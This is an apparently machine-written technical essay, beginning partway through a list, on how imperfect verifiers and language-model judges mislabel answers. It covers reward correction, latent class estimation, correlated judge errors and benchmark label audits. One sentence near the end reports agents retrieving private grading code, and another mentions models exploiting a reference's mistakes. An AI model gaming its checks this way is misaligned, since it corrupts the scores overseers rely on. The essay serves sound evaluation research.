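1. A fast rule-based checker accepts or rejects every response.
2. Each rejected response has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a small language-model verifier, for a second opinion.
3. The number of rejections that TinyV overturns, divided by 0.1, estimates how many right answers the checker rejected.
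4. The false negative rate is that estimate divided by the sum of the estimate and the number of accepted responses.
5. The new rate gets a weight of 10% and the previous running average gets 90%, which smooths out chance variation.

Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses, and TinyV overturns 15 of the rejections it reviews. Scaled up to all rejections, that gives an estimated 150 wrongly rejected answers and a false negative rate of 150/550, or 27%. This procedure assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV, the reference here, is always right. Any mistakes TinyV makes carry over into the correction. If five of the 15 reversals were mistakes, the true rate would be about 20%.

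The table shows the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

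The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts at each problem, it beat the checker for only two of the four models. A language-model judge used as the only source of reward did worse than the checker for every model.

Appeals without the correction, in which TinyV's reversals directly change the rewards, did worse than the checker for three of the four models. This may be partly because only a tenth of the rejections were reviewed, so two equally good answers could receive different rewards. In a separate study reported by Gupta and Joshi, TinyV was available for every rejection. Scores rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer.

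The gains are much larger with artificial errors. Cai and colleagues made the verifier reject 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers. J was positive for every format, but uncorrected training reduced the smaller Qwen math model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and with the forward correction to 31.9%. The verifier made the same error each time an answer to the same question was repeated, which breaks the theory's assumption of random errors and may explain the decline without correction.

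Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key. On keys made from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when researchers gave it the true error rates. It applies one rate to the whole dataset, so it can't reverse the reward on the questions where J is negative. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for this kind of error.

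## Checking references against one another

Rechecking labels requires someone who knows the right answers, and for many tasks nobody does. Doctors have the same problem with infections for which no perfect test exists. Epidemiologists can estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how the tests agree and disagree, without knowing who is infected. Developers can apply these methods to judges and verifiers, but the simplest methods assume that the tests don't share mistakes, and AI references often do.

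### Two verifiers and two batches

Hui and Walter proposed the best-known method in 1980. It needs two tests and two populations, and the condition must be more common in one population than the other. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts the method to machine learning, with classifiers in place of medical tests.

Suppose verifiers A and B each check 1,000 answers from a strong model and 1,000 from a weak one. As before, θ is the share of a model's answers that are right, and s and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that a verifier accepts. If the verifiers make independent mistakes, each batch splits into four groups:

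- both accept: θ s_A s_B + (1 − θ) f_A f_B
- only A accepts: θ s_A (1 − s_B) + (1 − θ) f_A (1 − f_B)
- only B accepts: θ (1 − s_A) s_B + (1 − θ) (1 − f_A) f_B
- neither accepts: θ (1 − s_A) (1 − s_B) + (1 − θ) (1 − f_A) (1 − f_B)

The four shares add up to 100%, so each batch gives three independent numbers. Two batches give six, which matches the six unknowns: s and f for each verifier, and θ for each model. One batch alone would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

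| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 325 | 225 | 75 | 375 |
| Weak model | 81 | 189 | 79 | 651 |

The solution takes four steps, in which J is again s − f.

1. A accepts 55% of the strong model's answers and 27% of the weak model's, a difference of 0.28. B accepts 40% and 16%, a difference of 0.24. Each difference equals the verifier's J times D, the gap between the two models' θ.
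2. If the verdicts were unrelated, both verifiers would accept 0.55 × 0.40 = 22% of the strong model's answers. They accept 32.5%, an excess of 0.105. For the weak model the excess is 0.0378. Each excess equals θ(1 − θ) × J_A × J_B.
3. Dividing each excess by 0.28 × 0.24 removes both values of J. This leaves θ(1 − θ)/D² = 1.5625 for the strong model and 0.5625 for the weak one.
4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives θ = 0.5 for the strong model. Then D² = 0.25/1.5625 = 0.16, so D is either 0.4 or −0.4.

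| | D = 0.4 | D = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Weak model's answers that are right | 10% | 90% |
| Right answers that A accepts | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that A accepts | 20% | 90% |
| Right answers that B accepts | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that B accepts | 10% | 70% |

Both columns produce the same counts, so only an assumption can exclude the second, which is another mirror-image solution. Knowing which model is stronger is enough here. The usual assumption, that J is positive, is a weak requirement. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest model accepted 78.6% of wrong answers and still had a positive J of about 0.09. The majority of its repeated votes on a wrong answer would usually be wrong, but a statistical model that estimates both error rates can still use those votes.

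Researchers can also express trust as a starting belief. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) estimates a separate sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f) for each judge. It makes no initial assumption about the accuracy of automated judges but assumes that human judges are probably accurate.

The two populations must also differ enough in accuracy. If the models were right 50% and 45% of the time, the differences in step 1 would be only about three points, and chance alone moves them by about two. Each verifier's error rates must also be the same in both batches, so pairing a strong model with a weak one is risky, because the strong model's mistakes can be harder to spot.

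### Estimates on real data and on streams

Slote and Lee tested the method on census records for 6,513 people. Two classifiers predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the two populations.

| | True rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly flagged, classifier 1 | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Lower earners wrongly flagged, classifier 2 | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| High earners missed, classifier 1 | 55.4% | 39.2% |
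| High earners missed, classifier 2 | 47.7% | 20.7% |

All four error-rate estimates were too low, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true rate. On a smaller dataset of breast tumours, all four intervals contained the true error rates, but the method estimated that 82% of the tumours in one group were malignant, when the true share was 64%.

The method can also run on unlabelled streams. A program keeps running totals for the four groups in each population and solves the equations again after every new item, so a developer could monitor two judges in live use. In Slote and Lee's demonstration on the tumour data, the solution was so unstable at first that they left out the first 250 steps. After that, the estimated average of sensitivity and specificity was 96% for one classifier and 73% for the other. The error rates they calculated from the labels give averages of 84% and 88%,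 so the estimates ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order.

The trouble arose partly because the tumours came from a single population. A clustering program split them into two groups and kept reassigning old tumours as new ones arrived. A developer with two natural sources of work would avoid that problem. But running totals also mix old verdicts with new ones, so detecting drift would require totals for recent items only, which would give noisier estimates.

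### When the tests share mistakes

The method treats excess agreement as evidence of accuracy, but verifiers also agree when they make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B keep the same individual error rates, but both accept 8% of wrong answers instead of 2%, and 69% of right answers instead of 63%. Solving the equations for the new counts gives these results:

| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
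| Right answers that A accepts | 90% | 99% |
| Wrong answers that A accepts | 20% | 11% |
| Right answers that B accepts | 70% | 78% |
| Wrong answers that B accepts | 10% | 2% |
| Weak model's answers that are right | 10% | 18% |

Both verifiers now appear much better than they are. The equations still fit the counts perfectly, because six unknowns can match six numbers, so the developer can't detect the error from the data.

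With more tests, there can be more independent numbers than unknowns, and the extra numbers can be used to check the model's fit. Four tests on one population, for example, supply 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated this case with 504 combinations of settings and 1,000 datasets for each. Tests 1 and 2 shared errors on infected patients, but the fitted model assumed that all four tests made errors independently. The Hui–Walter method also uses a latent class model, called "latent" because nobody observes the true class.

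The model overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of datasets. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients per dataset, coverage fell to 5% because more data made the intervals narrower around the wrong value.

The usual check of fit often flagged the wrong tests. It found unexplained agreement between tests 1 and 2, which shared errors, in 12.1% of datasets, and between tests 3 and 4, which didn't, in 64.9%. The model tends to fit the pair that agrees most, usually the pair that shares errors, which leaves the other pair's agreement unexplained. The check worked properly mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. A developer who used it to find colluding judges would therefore often flag honest judges instead.

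### Models that allow for shared errors

One remedy is to give each item a hidden value, h, that affects several tests at once. In medicine it might be the severity of an infection, and for a judge it might be how well an answer hides its mistake. The chance that a test detects the condition in item i becomes

σ(α + β × hᵢ)

where α sets the test's general sensitivity and β sets how strongly it depends on the hidden value. With β = 0, the tests are independent again.

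Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests, four of which shared errors. When the shared errors occurred on infected patients and the model didn't account for them, the 95% interval for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of runs. Allowing for the dependence raised this to 97%. When the tests were independent, allowing for dependence on infected patients reduced precision very little. They therefore recommend allowing for it even when it may not exist.

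Treating the fifth test as perfect was worse than wrongly assuming independence. That test missed 35% of infections, so the other tests seemed to raise false alarms whenever they caught an infection it had missed. Their estimated specificity was 10 to 20 points too low, and the intervals never contained the true values. A more accurate reference would bias the estimates less, so this result isn't a reason for developers to abandon good expert labels.

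*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares models that use a single hidden value with more flexible models that give each pair of tests its own correlation. The flexible models did better overall. The single-value models failed when correlations varied a lot between pairs, and were sometimes worse than models that assume independence.

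With four tests, the flexible model has 21 unknowns but only 15 independent numbers to estimate them from, so the remaining information has to come from the starting assumptions. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) cites earlier work in which models with different patterns of dependence fitted the same data equally well but gave different accuracies. A better model of dependence therefore reduces the need for trusted labels but doesn't remove it.

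### Why AI references make the same mistakes

Two judges can share errors because they learned from the same web pages or preference datasets, because one company built both, or because they follow the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models scoring the same rubrics, and its subtitle describes the decision models as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". A reference also stops being independent once its verdicts are used in training.

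Researchers measure this overlap by marking each judge right or wrong on every item and correlating the errors. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. However many judges a developer adds, the result can't exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several groups of judges on preference pairs.

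| Source | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

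Judges from different companies still make correlated errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the pair with the most similar errors, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

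Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Estimating the judges' reliabilities with the Dawid–Skene method didn't help, and on one dataset it lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Human labelers share errors too, but less. By Kohli's estimate, ten human labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same tasks.

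The average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges strongly biased toward one position had favoured the losing response. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the majority became less reliable, but the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This drop would have made the panel look more independent, with the number of effective votes rising from 3.4 to 6.0.

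### What many models reveal about a label

A large group of models can help to audit the labels themselves. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Item response theory is the branch of exam statistics that includes the Rasch model. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Their version is

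P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

where c is the chance of a match at very low ability, a sets how sharply the chance changes with ability, and d is the chance of a match for an arbitrarily strong model. With a sound label, d should be close to 1. These invented figures show the patterns that distinguish a hard question from a wrong label:

| | Weak models | Average models | Strong models |
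|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right label | 80% match | 95% match | 99% match |
| Hard question, right label | 50% match | 55% match | 80% match |
| Wrong label | 50% match | 30% match | 5% match |

Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the d = 0 curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the label, so the label is suspect. The method works only if most labels are right, because otherwise it would rank the worst models as strongest.

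The indicator flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out the ambiguous ones, 95% had a wrong label. Simply counting disagreements among the ten strongest models did almost as well, at 91.5%, while counting all models equally reached 73.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving strong models more weight.

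Land and Bikel traced many errors to mechanical labelling rules, including one that marked a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without checking.

GPT-5.4 produced the verdicts behind these percentages by combining several strong models' judgements, so a mistake that strong models share could make a correct label look wrong. The same pattern appears when weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore offer the flagged items as a list for people to review, not as corrected labels.

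The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the suspect label on 78% of the preference questions that the indicator had flagged, while other reward models agreed on 38%. Its 40 million training pairs, drawn from public datasets, may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Either way, its benchmark score partly reflects agreement with mistaken labels. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the training data for this version are not public.

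Wrong labels can also inflate the measured correlation between judges' errors. When strong judges all answer a mislabelled question correctly, they all appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues measured errors on RewardBench 2, where Land and Bikel's indicator flagged about 10% of the questions. If 5% of labels were wrong and three judges each made independent mistakes on 3.5% of items, each judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would correlate at about 0.55. This is almost the same as the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for the three frontier models.

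Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used the small open models, which make so many mistakes that wrong labels matter less. Wrong labels probably don't explain all the dependence, since Kohli's nine judges still amounted to only 2.7 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. But they may still make the figure for the frontier judges too high.

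### Who checks the reference?

A second reference can check the first, but it needs checking too. No statistical method ends this regress, because each needs an assumption that the signals alone can't confirm. Developers can still choose assumptions that are easier to defend than the assumption that the reference is right.

*Diverse references* help if they work in different ways. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (2021) gives the example of finding a tumour by physical examination, a scan and a look at the tissue under a microscope. For code, the equivalents might be tests, an expert's review and a language-model judge. Several versions of one judge would do little to satisfy the 2q condition, because they can all fail together.

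A more independent group of judges isn't always more accurate, though. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier and small open judges correlated at only 0.07, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier models were right 93.3% of the time, even though they had only 1.4 effective votes.

*Small, fresh expert audits* can measure the errors that the other signals share. Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and the correlation between judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate two rates separately: how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer one model's response, and how often it agrees when they prefer the other's. A developer can then correct the judge's results for errors in either direction.

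The experts should also read items on which the signals agree, because if they see only the disagreements, they never see a mistake that all the signals share. Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant analysis, and Subtil and colleagues report that most experts, along with the US Food and Drug Administration, advise against using it to estimate a test's accuracy. If a panel is wrong on 9% of its unanimous verdicts, a random sample of 50 such verdicts has a 99% chance of including at least one mistake. If it is wrong on only 1%, the sample needs about 300 verdicts for a 95% chance.

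*Outcomes observed later* come from outside the scoring process. Examples are whether a software patch keeps working, whether a forecast comes true, and how often customers complain. The developer has to wait for these results and usually sees them only for answers that someone used. They can therefore reveal bad answers that a verifier accepted, but seldom good ones that it rejected. Where a mistake would do little harm, the developer can use a small random sample of rejected answers to check whether any were good.

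Preventing the learner from accessing the reference protects whatever independence the reference has. Even if developers never train on the reference's scores, a learner can access the reference through published labels or poorly secured files. In July 2026, OpenAI agents retrieved private grading code. Restricting access to the answers is as important as leaving them out of the training data.

Developers can also weaken a reference by using it too often. Suppose they compare 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent random error of about one point. The version with the highest score will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Each further choice based on the same reference adds to this effect and favours models that exploit the reference's mistakes. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing a version with one reference and then testing it with another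 that nobody has used for any earlier decision.
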